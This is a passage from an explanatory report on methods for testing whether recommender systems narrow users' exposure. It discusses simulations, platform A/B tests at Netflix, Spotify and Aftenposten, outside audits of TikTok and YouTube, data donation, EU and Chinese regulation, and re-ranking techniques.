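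The paper concludes that generative recommenders generally narrow exposure less than conventional ones, but its evidence is mixed. On office products, the generative recommenders TIGER and OneRec ended with less overlap between users' lists than the two conventional recommenders did. On toys, OneRec's lists had the most overlap of the four. The study didn't include a run with random recommendations or one without retraining, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the feedback loop.

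### How far simulated users match real ones

Simulated users may resemble real ones only in the respects that researchers build in. Barlacchi and colleagues took the number of purchases and each person's tendency to try new items from real records, but they had to assume how people weigh popularity against novelty. Yang and colleagues did not compare their simulated buyers' choices with those of real customers, and they ran each configuration only once. Their buyers also had to pick one of the five listed products in every round. The buyers could not search, shop elsewhere or buy nothing, so they could never buy a broader range of products than the lists contained.

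Simulations can exaggerate narrowing if they leave out the ways people find things without recommendations. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated recommendations for MovieLens users and found a substantial loss of diversity, whereas an earlier study of the site's logs had found only a slight one. The studies are not directly comparable, but the real users had other ways of finding films.

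The choice of measure can matter as much as the behaviour of the users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing earlier simulations, including one by Chaney and colleagues on retraining. Chaney and colleagues had measured the overlap between users whom the software classed as similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, which changed one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than perfect recommendations would when the original pairing was used, but some of the main recommenders made them less alike when users were paired by true tastes. Both pairings are reasonable, so the original conclusion depends on a detail that few readers would notice.

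To validate simulated users, a tester can hold back the last few months of real records and check whether the simulation reproduces them. The tester should compare how often people repeat a choice, how broad their consumption is, and how often they accept a recommendation at each position on the list. Simulated users that match the records might still react wrongly to a feed that no real user has seen. A stronger test is to simulate a past experiment in which the platform changed its feed, and compare the predicted change in behavior with the actual one.

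How much realism a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of a physical model of San Francisco Bay, on which army engineers tested a proposed dam in the 1950s. The engineers needed a forecast, so they calibrated the model with measurements from the bay. A simulation meant only to show that a mechanism is possible can be much simpler. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) likewise describes isolating one factor at a time as the main strength of simulation, and says that much work remains on validating the results.

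Some conclusions therefore hold even if the users are unrealistic. If a recommender covers only 25 items before anyone has used it, that finding doesn't depend on assumptions about users. If a measure finds narrowing among users who never follow a recommendation, a tester can't use that measure to show that the recommender causes narrowing. Rankings of recommenders are less reliable. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that a recommender that does well in simulation may not do well in practice, so a tester should trust a ranking only if it stays the same under several different models of user behaviour. Estimates of how much narrowing occurs, and how quickly, are the least reliable. If narrowing takes 15 rounds in a simulation with uncalibrated users, it might take 15 days or 15 months on Dana's site, or not happen at all.

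## Running randomised experiments inside a platform

A platform can get better evidence than matched groups or simulations provide by randomly assigning people to two versions of the recommender. Random assignment spreads curious people, new parents and World Cup fans about equally across both groups. If one group's viewing ends up narrower by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions probably caused it.

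### Assigning people to versions

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Spotify sorted its users into 10,000 buckets by a code computed from the username, then randomly assigned each of 180 buckets to one of two lists of suggested podcasts. It reused the buckets from one experiment to the next, so people in the same bucket had been through the same earlier tests. Holtz and colleagues therefore allowed for similarities within buckets when they calculated their margins of error.

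A tester should also check the sizes of the groups. The Spotify groups given personalised suggestions had 1% fewer people on average than the others, a gap too large to be chance. The researchers attribute this to errors in generating the recommendations. A missing 1% could distort an effect of 1%, though it hardly matters when the effect is large.

In a *holdback* test, the baseline is an old version of the recommender, which a small control group keeps while everyone else gets each update. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day holdback test at Netflix with 8,559,252 subscribers, run between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the treatment group got every improvement to personalisation that Netflix released during the test.

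A holdback measures the combined effect of many small changes that might be hard to detect separately. It can't show whether the recommender narrows viewing compared with having no recommender, because both groups have one.

### Outcomes to fix in advance

Before the test starts, the tester should write down the five lines of the specification, the main index of breadth, and how to treat people who consume nothing. In Spotify's test, this last choice determined the direction of the result. With personalised suggestions, the average entropy of podcast categories was 11.5% lower among people who played at least one podcast, but 21% higher across everyone in the test.

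Both figures are correct. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of zero, and personalisation raised the whole group's average by increasing the number of people who played a podcast by 36%. But leaving out the people who played nothing undoes the randomisation, because the personalised list attracted some listeners whom the other list did not. Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate who would have played a podcast whichever list they saw. Among those people, entropy was 11.3% lower with the personalised list. That estimate depends on the three traits accounting for all relevant differences between listeners, but they do not measure differences in curiosity.

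The tester also needs enough people in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a given loss, that number is roughly 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the loss. If the effective number of topics has a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a loss of 0.1 takes about 2,300 people per group, and detecting a loss of 0.05 takes four times as many.

### How long to run the test

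The length of the test should suit the layer being measured. Computing the effect for each week helps to show whether the test has run long enough. If the gap between the groups is still growing in the last week, the final figure is not the long-run effect.

If real users behaved like those simulated by Barlacchi and colleagues, a gap found after a month would stay about the same, whereas a strong feedback loop would widen it. In the Netflix test, the gains in engagement were stable or growing from week to week. But the treatment group kept receiving updates, so any growth may have come from improvements to the recommender rather than from users responding slowly.

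Measuring both groups after they return to the same version can also show whether people's tastes have changed. At Spotify, the differences shrank quickly once the test ended, which suggests that two weeks of suggestions had little lasting effect. The follow-up ran until mid-July, but its later weeks are harder to interpret because Spotify gave everyone the personalised suggestions in late May, so the control group may have caught up.

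### When one group influences the other

Suppose Dana's site tests a new version of its recommender that suggests videos on unfamiliar topics more often. People in the treatment group watch some of these videos, and the site learns who likes them. If both versions train on the same logs, the old version learns this too and starts recommending the videos to the control group. The groups become more alike, and the test underestimates the effect the new version would have if everyone used it.

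Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error *symbiosis bias*. In the simplest case of their model, it equals γ₀ − γ₁, where γ₀ is the benefit that either version gets from the old version's data and γ₁ is the benefit that either gets from the new version's data. Suppose people see 3.0 topics with the old version and 3.2 with the new one before either learns from the new version's data. Data from the new version would add 0.4 topics under either version if everyone produced it, and data from the old version adds nothing. The error is then 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 topics.

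| Design, with half of the users on each version | Topics, old version | Topics, new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester wants to know: everyone on one version | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared training data | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Each version trains on its own users' data | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole clusters of similar users, with 10% of the influence crossing between clusters | 3.02 | 3.58 | 0.56 |

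Training each version only on its own users' data stops the old version from benefiting from the new version's data, but with an even split, each version then learns from only half of the users. The problem is worse if the new version has 1% of users and the old one 99%, because the new version then has much less data to learn from. A platform can avoid that imbalance by giving a separate copy of the old version to another 1% of users, training it only on their data, and comparing the new version with that copy alone.

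Assigning whole clusters of people with similar viewing, such as countries, keeps most of the influence within a group. This works well only if the clusters have little in common, and it makes the estimate less precise because there are far fewer clusters than people. Another design divides the videos between the groups as well as the users. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, this design usually reduced the error most and clustering reduced it least, but the outcome was how often people accepted an item. Dividing the videos seems a poor choice for a test of breadth, because halving the catalogue may itself change how broadly people watch.

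A platform could also switch everyone back and forth between versions. This removes influence between groups, but effects such as changes in taste carry over from one period to the next.

There is some field evidence of symbiosis bias. A large platform assigned whole countries to a version that promoted recently published content. In the control countries, engagement with such content rose more where viewing habits were similar to those in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof, but the pattern is what one would expect if the old version had learned from the new one's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) adds that completely isolating the two groups is often infeasible.

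A tester should cut the feedback loop between the versions but has to keep the loop within each version, since that loop may be causing the narrowing.

A test that divides users also misses changes in what producers supply. Both groups choose from the same catalogue, and someone who makes accordion lessons responds to their total audience, not just the part in the treatment group. If a new version halves that audience among 1% of users, the teacher loses 0.5% of it and keeps making lessons. If everyone gets the new version, the teacher may stop, leaving fewer lessons even for people who search for them. Holtz and colleagues expect a change in the diversity of listening to affect whether producers make many cheap niche shows or a few expensive ones with broad appeal. Assigning whole countries or language areas to one version would capture some of this response if most producers serve one market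 and the test lasts long enough for them to react.

### What better recommendations did at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues divided Netflix's titles by number of plays into the top 5%, the next 45% and the bottom half. The updated recommender shifted both recommendations and plays from the top group to the middle one and barely changed the bottom half's share. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares, whose reciprocal is the inverse Simpson index. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays, so the range of titles users were collectively shown broadened much more than the range they watched.

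Their explanation is that a recommender suggests popular titles when it can't predict well what someone wants. Better software can use the same data to match people with moderately popular titles. The least popular titles still have too little data for this, and the most popular ones already reach the people who want them.

The makers of moderately popular films and series therefore gained audience share. The effect on viewers is less clear. The average subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles, while total plays rose by 0.62% and hours watched by 0.37%. The study did not measure whether subscribers watched more kinds of title, and someone could raise their count of distinct titles just by adding a fourth crime drama to three others. An average can also hide people whose viewing narrowed.

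*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what people would watch if Netflix used a much simpler recommender. In the model, a viewer picks one title or none each day. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the person's viewing history, and increases if it appears in a prominent place on the home page. The researchers estimated the model from 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US users, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from.

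Recommended titles are usually ones the person would have liked anyway, so the model has to separate the effect of the recommendation from existing taste. It compares people whom the recommender represents similarly but who happened to see different titles, partly because the system makes some recommendations at random. To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of the rest. The researchers then calculated how much of the viewing lost by the demoted titles shifted to other titles and how much stopped altogether. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

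The table gives the model's estimates of what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender. The last column converts the change in concentration into the effective number of titles watched across all users.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing | Effective number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | +3% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −30% |
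| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | −27% |

By this estimate, random recommendations would reduce engagement by a sixth and add very little collective diversity. The current system is also far less concentrated than the other two. The Gini coefficient varied by about 1% at most across the four systems, so a tester who used only that measure would have missed the difference in concentration.

These figures need more caution than those from the holdback. The validation experiment changed the home page about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a page of random titles is a much bigger change. The model also assumes that people would trust random suggestions as much as the current ones, so Zielnicki and colleagues think it probably underestimates the losses in engagement. Their matrix factorisation was a basic, untuned version, not the system Netflix once used. The figures also cover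 only collective diversity.

### A newspaper that added some personalisation

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. It ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023 and included about 58,000 subscribers who used the mobile front page. Editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand, and software filled the remaining positions from a pool the editors chose. For the control group, the software ranked articles by popularity (50%), recency (25%) and recent click rate (25%). For the treatment group, it reduced these weights to 40%, 20% and 20%, and based the remaining 20% of the score on each reader's past clicks, using matrix factorisation.

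Personalisation spread articles slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles shown and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles clicked. These effects were small, with a Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one) of about 0.10 for articles shown and 0.05 for clicks. The software showed 245 different articles on an average day with personalisation and 142 without.

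Holzleitner and colleagues expect readers to become better informed, but their measures are collective and can improve while each reader's page narrows. With personalisation, each reader saw about 12% fewer articles but clicked on about 1% more. They saw fewer because they scrolled less before finding something to read. Measuring the effective number of sections per reader would have shown whether individuals read more broadly.

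The reported significance is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the main test on sections treated every showing or click as independent. The experiment assigned readers to groups, and one reader may click on dozens of sports articles. The groups may have influenced each other too. Both rankings relied on recent clicks, and if those counts included everyone's clicks, the treatment group's reading would have changed the control group's page.

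### Why Spotify's podcast test points the other way

The Spotify test took place in 17 countries over two weeks in April and May 2019. Everyone in the test saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. In the treatment group, a neural network selected the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographics. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

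Personalisation narrowed individual listening. Among people who listened, average entropy fell from 0.62 to 0.55, which is equivalent to a fall from about 1.9 to 1.7 equally used categories. Personalisation also made different listeners' choices less alike. A measure of how far listeners' category mixes differ from the average rose by 6%, and plays were spread more evenly across the 1,000 most-played podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

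The evidence for individual narrowing is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. Listeners played fewer than two podcasts each on average, and the researchers divided each podcast equally among its category tags. A single podcast therefore has an entropy of 1.39 if it is tagged as comedy, education, family and stories, but zero if it is tagged only as comedy. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer tags. The row of suggestions also disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, and the suggestions never changed during the test, so the experiment mostly tested people's first choice and had no feedback loop.

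| Study | Baseline | Length | Individual breadth | Collective breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | The recommender at the start of the test | 60 days | 1.2% more titles, kinds not measured | Plays 1.2% less concentrated |
| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix | Simpler recommenders, in a model | 35 days of data | Not measured | Viewing less concentrated than with popular titles or matrix factorisation |
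| Holzleitner and colleagues, Aftenposten | A ranking without personalisation | 34 days | Not measured | Clicks slightly more even across sections |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Popular podcasts for each demographic group | Two weeks | Entropy 11.5% lower among listeners | Plays more even across podcasts |

Much of the disagreement disappears when individual and collective breadth are considered separately. Collective breadth rose in all three experiments. Only the Spotify study measured how many kinds of content each person consumed, so the other two don't contradict its finding that individuals consumed a narrower range.

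The baseline explains much of the agreement on collective breadth. Spotify's control group got a popularity list, and Aftenposten's old ranking gave half its weight to popularity. Popularity lists are easy to beat on this measure. The result can differ when the baseline is no recommender. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which introducing a recommender reduced collective diversity and left individual diversity the same or slightly higher. That experiment also counted products rather than categories, which may explain part of the difference.

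How much a recommender concentrates viewing also depends on the quality of its algorithm. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, matrix factorisation concentrates viewing nearly as much as a list of popular titles does, so experiments with older recommenders may be a poor guide to current ones. Yet Aftenposten used matrix factorisation and got a more even spread across articles, probably because its baseline heavily favoured popular ones.

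The domains differ too. Aftenposten's editors controlled the pool of articles, Netflix's subscribers had long viewing histories, and Spotify's participants were choosing a first podcast. Duration is harder to assess because no test lasted more than 60 days. None of them could have detected individual narrowing that takes a year to build up.

The companies took part in all four studies. Everyone who wrote the holdback study worked for Netflix during the project, and Netflix employees and one paid contractor wrote the modelling study. Three of the six authors on the Aftenposten study worked for the newspaper's owner, Schibsted. Four of the six authors on the Spotify study were employees, and Holtz did the analysis as an intern there. Inside access made the experiments possible, but a company that grants it can also decide which results outsiders see.

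None of the studies measured goals. A platform could measure them fairly cheaply by asking a random sample from each group what they use the service to achieve, once before the test and again three months later. A few thousand answers per group would be enough to detect a moderate difference in the effective number of goals. The platform would have to invite the same number of people from each group and compare response rates, because someone who has given up on learning the accordion through the site may also be less willing to answer its survey.

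## Testing a platform from outside

Researchers, regulators and journalists outside a company can't assign its users to different versions of the recommender. They can run their own accounts, ask users for their records, change what users see in their browsers, or build a copy of the platform. Costs rise roughly in that order, from a few emulated phones to thousands of paid participants.

### Test accounts

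A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that a program operates by fixed rules. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, gave each account an interest in gaming, food or both. The program used a language model to classify each video as matching the account's interest or not, based on its description and hashtags. It rewatched and liked each matching video and followed its creator. About 67% of the videos in the gaming accounts' feeds matched, and 52% in the food accounts'. The share of matching videos began to rise after 66 videos on average for gaming and 140 for food. The TikTok users in *Counting How the Seconds Count* saw 332 videos on an average day, so the rise could begin within a day.

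The accounts with both interests treated gaming and food videos the same way, but in a model of their feeds, gaming made up 49% of videos and food 18%. TikTok may simply have had more gaming videos to offer. Even so, a person with two hobbies could end up seeing much less of one without preferring the other.

Test accounts show how a system responds to a specified pattern of behaviour, but not how often real people behave that way. Hardly anyone likes every gaming video and follows everyone who makes one, so 67% is probably closer to an upper limit than to the figure for a typical gamer's feed.

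To compare two behaviours fairly, a tester needs accounts with the same history. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded the messages that TikTok's phone app sent while one account watched videos, then sent equivalent messages from new accounts. These copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account. In one experiment, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it and 16% for copies that skipped it.

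In a larger experiment, some accounts skipped a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. They soon saw more of it than accounts that kept skipping it. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The word fits someone trying to give up gambling, but if Dana went back to watching accordion lessons, the same response would show that the lessons were still reachable. The statistical test treated 200 videos from one account as independent observations, which overstates the certainty of each run.

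Findings from test accounts go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits but reproduced their results poorly. It suggests that recommended videos had become significantly more diverse within three years. Location strongly affected what accounts saw. TikTok flagged one account as suspicious, so the researchers couldn't complete its runs. Results may not carry over between platforms either. One simulated user in *PersonaAct* had a Bubble Escape Potential of 0.27 on Bilibili but 0.11 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. A tester should at least run several identical accounts at once to see how much their feeds differ by chance.

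### Bots that first copy a real user

A biased feed on a test account doesn't show that the recommender makes anyone's viewing more biased, because people might have chosen the same videos without it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's effect from people's own choices. They selected 125 viewing histories from desktop browsing records that the media research company Nielsen collected from 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Most of the 125 came from heavy viewers of far-right news, whose histories made up only about 1% of the total.

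Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each real person's viewing history. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The second always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the home page. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that followed the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist content and grew with the amount of far-right content in their history. It didn't change noticeably over the 60 videos. Even after several far-right videos in a row, recommendations were mostly more moderate than what the person chose next. This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not generally pushing viewers of far-right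 news further than they went themselves.

This comparison is weaker evidence about narrowing. YouTube may have suggested many of the real person's 60 videos and influenced their tastes for years before, so their path isn't a baseline without recommendations. The design compares someone who chooses among recommendations, searches and links with a bot that accepts whatever the site suggests. An average partisan score also doesn't measure breadth. Sixty videos from one centrist channel would average about zero, and so would thirty from each extreme. A tester could run the same bots and compute the effective number of topics instead.

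A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjusted when a viewer's interests changed. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebars looked like those of a centrist viewer. The home page also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots began with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the home page adjusted more slowly. This fits YouTube's explanation that the sidebar depends mainly on the current video and the home page on watch history.

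Fast forgetting helps people who want to drop an interest, but it could hurt those who want to keep one. If 30 football videos were enough to clear accordion videos from Dana's sidebar, a few evenings of tired viewing would remove them. The bots also received their centrist videos from another person's record, so they didn't have to find them through the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and they can't rule out that YouTube would respond differently at normal speed.

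### Reranking YouTube's suggestions with language models

The bots had recorded the sidebar after every video. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test what would happen if a language model reordered the suggestions. Each of the 9,848 test cases combined ten videos that a person had watched, at least five of them about politics or society, with the 30 suggestions that followed. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8) used summaries of the transcripts to rank the suggestions by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. In a second version, the models were also instructed to broaden topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme content.

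The main results cover right-leaning histories, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. The researchers calculated the probability that a congenial video, meaning one that shared the person's political leaning, would rank above a video that was not congenial. This probability was 0.50 in YouTube's own order, which favoured neither kind, and between 0.59 and 0.71 with the plain instructions. The top ten suggestions also covered a narrower range of views with those instructions. Their entropy across five political categories fell from 1.51 to about 1.3, which is equivalent to a fall from about 2.8 to 2.5 equally common categories if the entropy is in bits.

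The table gives the same probability for conspiratorial or extreme videos.

| Model | YouTube's order | Plain instructions | Instructions with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Sol did not promote such videos even without constraints. In a separate test that explicitly asked for partisan rankings, it refused 590 of 600 requests. A platform that replaced one model with another could therefore change what people see without changing its instructions. Ranking without a language model also carries risk. Ranking videos only by the similarity of their text to the person's history gave 0.68, higher than for any of the three models.

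With the constraints, the rankings still matched people's recent topics slightly better than YouTube's order did. The constraints demoted extreme content but did not detectably widen the range of political views compared with YouTube's order.

GPT-4o-mini also labelled the videos, so it did both the ranking and the grading in the first row of the table. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because the constraints had a larger effect on the other two models. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 62% of the videos it marked as conspiratorial or extreme.

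YouTube's score of 0.50 for congenial videos describes only the order of the 30 suggestions, so it doesn't show that the sidebar was balanced. If 27 of them shared the person's politics and YouTube shuffled the list, the score would still be about 0.50. The measure can't detect narrowing that happened when YouTube chose the 30. The study also had no feedback loop, because nobody watched videos from the reordered lists.

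### Donated records

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of their data, and they can then donate it to researchers. Donated records show what real people saw over months, on phones as well as computers.

The 100 donors in *Counting How the Seconds Count* had seen an average of about 39,000 different TikTok videos each. Software sorted the videos into 100 clusters by their images and sound. A person's top five clusters on a single day took up about half of that day's watch time, but their top five over six months took up only 22% of the total, because about four of the daily five changed from one day to the next. Chance explains part of this gap, because the researchers picked each day's top five after the fact, and random variation puts some clusters ahead on any given day. A tester could measure how much by shuffling each person's videos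 across days and repeating the calculation.

Donated data can also show how unusual a test account's feed is. Stuttgarter Zeitung reports that in an analysis of data from nearly 700 German TikTok users, less than 4% of the clips in the average feed were explicitly political, even at the height of a federal election campaign. A test account that played every political video to the end would presumably have had far more of them in its feed.

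The main weakness of data donation is that the people who take part may not be representative. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that of 1,590 survey participants invited to donate their TikTok data, only 430 signed up and 203 of those never followed through, so at most 14% of those invited donated. People who worry about privacy are probably under-represented, and they may use the app differently.

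Donated files can be incomplete too. *Counting How the Seconds Count* could analyse only about 70% of the videos in each history, partly because creators had deleted some or made them private. If the missing videos were mostly about a few topics, the measured breadth would be wrong. A tester also has to decide whether advertisements count as exposure, since they made up 18% of the videos in the Danish TikTok data for Analyse & Tal's *What the tech giants don't want you to know*. Even a complete file has no baseline, because it can't show what the person would have seen under another recommender.

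### Changing the feed in the browser

A browser extension can hide or reorder items in someone's own feed, so outsiders can run a randomised experiment without the company's help. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, participants browsed TikTok for two ten-minute sessions, and an extension secretly removed random videos from one of them. Among the online participants, removing 5% made no detectable difference to how engaging they found the session. Removing 30% lowered the average rating from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. Large changes may therefore alter people's behaviour by making the feed less engaging, regardless of how they affect its breadth. A control group that loses the same number of videos at random would account for this.

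Researchers can use browser extensions to test a feed's effects on attitudes as well as viewing. Ghasemian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reranking hostile partisan posts in social media feeds changed how people felt about the opposing party.

An extension that only hides or reorders items is limited to what the platform sends. It could remove football from Dana's home page, but it couldn't show which accordion lessons another recommender would have found. The platform may also treat a hidden video as skipped and adjust the feed accordingly. Browser extensions also miss most TikTok use, because about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices, according to Kaplan and colleagues.

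### Replicas of a platform

Researchers who build a replica of a platform control every recommendation and can question participants before and after they use it. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, the first about gun control and the other three about the minimum wage.

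In the first three experiments, participants began with a video that took one side of the issue. They then chose up to four more videos, each from a menu of four real YouTube recommendations. For half of the participants, two videos on each menu agreed with the one they had just watched and two opposed it. For the rest, three agreed and one opposed it. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and they spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

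The slanted menu led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Random picks would have shifted those rates by about 12 points, so much of the change may reflect what was on offer. But people also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

Attitudes barely changed. The slanted menu had a statistically significant effect on policy views in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which series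 they watched made no detectable difference to their views.

The researchers narrowed the menus themselves and measured whether people's opinions changed as a result. They did not test whether YouTube narrows what people see, though people sometimes cite such results as evidence that filter bubbles don't exist. The results on viewing are more relevant to narrowing, and they show that people with a narrower menu watched a narrower mix.

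Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues found a median exposure of 101 seconds in comparable studies. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of daily use, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups. The menus depended on the last video and not on the person's history, so personalisation could not build up. Both issues are also prominent, and many people already have opinions on them. Every video on the menu concerned the same policy, so the experiment could not test whether people lose interests or goals. Testing that would require a replica with a varied catalogue and participants who came back for months, which few research budgets would cover.

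### What the law gives testers

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Neither article lists narrowing as a risk, so a tester has to connect it to one that is listed, which is fairly easy when the narrowing affects election news and much harder when it leads someone to give up a hobby.

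Article 40 lets researchers request data that is already public on the platform. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. The European Commission's examples of such internal data include data on recommendations and the results of platforms' own experiments. In principle, this access weakens a company's control over which test results outsiders see. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so a newspaper would normally need an academic partner. The German TikTok analysis came from such a partnership, between the broadcaster BR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the University of Zurich.

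Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. People who choose this version differ from those who don't, so a tester can recruit volunteers and ask a random half of them to switch to it for three months. The tester collects donated records and answers about goals from everyone, then compares the two groups as assigned, whether or not people complied, to preserve the randomisation. The tester also has to check that the setting stays on. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram remember Dutch users' choice of an unprofiled feed, because the apps kept switching back.

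The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it provisionally concluded that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data. In February 2026 it provisionally concluded that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised recommender. A provisional conclusion is not final, and the company can contest it.

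China regulates narrowing more directly. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required services to let people turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the labels used to target them. Providers that could influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. In a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, regulators told platforms to prevent "information cocoons", a Chinese term close to "filter bubble", by making recommendations more varied and not pushing very similar content. The regulators set no numerical threshold for a cocoon, and the rules give independent researchers no right to data like the one in Article 40. Outside testers in China therefore have to rely mainly on test accounts, volunteers and whatever data the platforms release.

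## Widening what people see and pursue, and checking that it worked

A platform can widen its recommendations without any input from users, give users controls, or ask them what they are trying to achieve. A remedy that requires little from users will reach more of them, including those who never open a settings page, but it leaves the company to decide what they should see more of.

### Re-ranking the list

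Re-ranking changes the order of a list after the software has scored the items. In the best-known method, maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998, the program fills the list one place at a time. Each remaining item gets the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity,

where similarity is measured against whichever item already on the list is most like it, and λ is the weight on relevance.

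Suppose λ is 0.7 and a football clip is already first on Dana's home page. Another football clip has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so it scores 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325. An accordion lesson has a relevance of 0.70 but a similarity of 0.1, so it scores 0.49 − 0.03 = 0.46 and takes second place. If λ were above about 0.84, the second football clip would take second place instead.

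Re-ranking takes little computation and works immediately, but it can only reorder the candidates that earlier stages have picked. If all thirty candidates are about football, the program will choose the football videos that are least alike. Dana may also scroll past the accordion lesson, so a more varied list doesn't necessarily widen what Dana watches.

### Proposing new interests

To widen the pool of candidates, a platform has to explore, which means showing people some items despite little evidence in their history that they will choose them. The crudest way is to show random items. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google used a language model to make better guesses about which items to try on a short-video platform with billions of users.

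Software first sorts the platform's videos into 761 clusters and describes each with keywords. It then picks two clusters from a person's recent viewing, and the language model names a different cluster the person might watch next. In the paper's example, the two clusters are about buses and tropical fruit, and the new one is about sharks and diving. Running the model at every visit would be too slow and expensive, so the engineers ran it once for each of the 579,121 ordered pairs of clusters and stored the answers in a table. An ordinary recommender then picks videos for that person from the proposed cluster.

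The engineers trained the model on 7,610 real cases in which someone had become interested in a cluster that was new to them. When they chose the cases at random, the model proposed a few clusters far too often, which could have reduced collective diversity. Choosing ten cases for each cluster largely fixed this.

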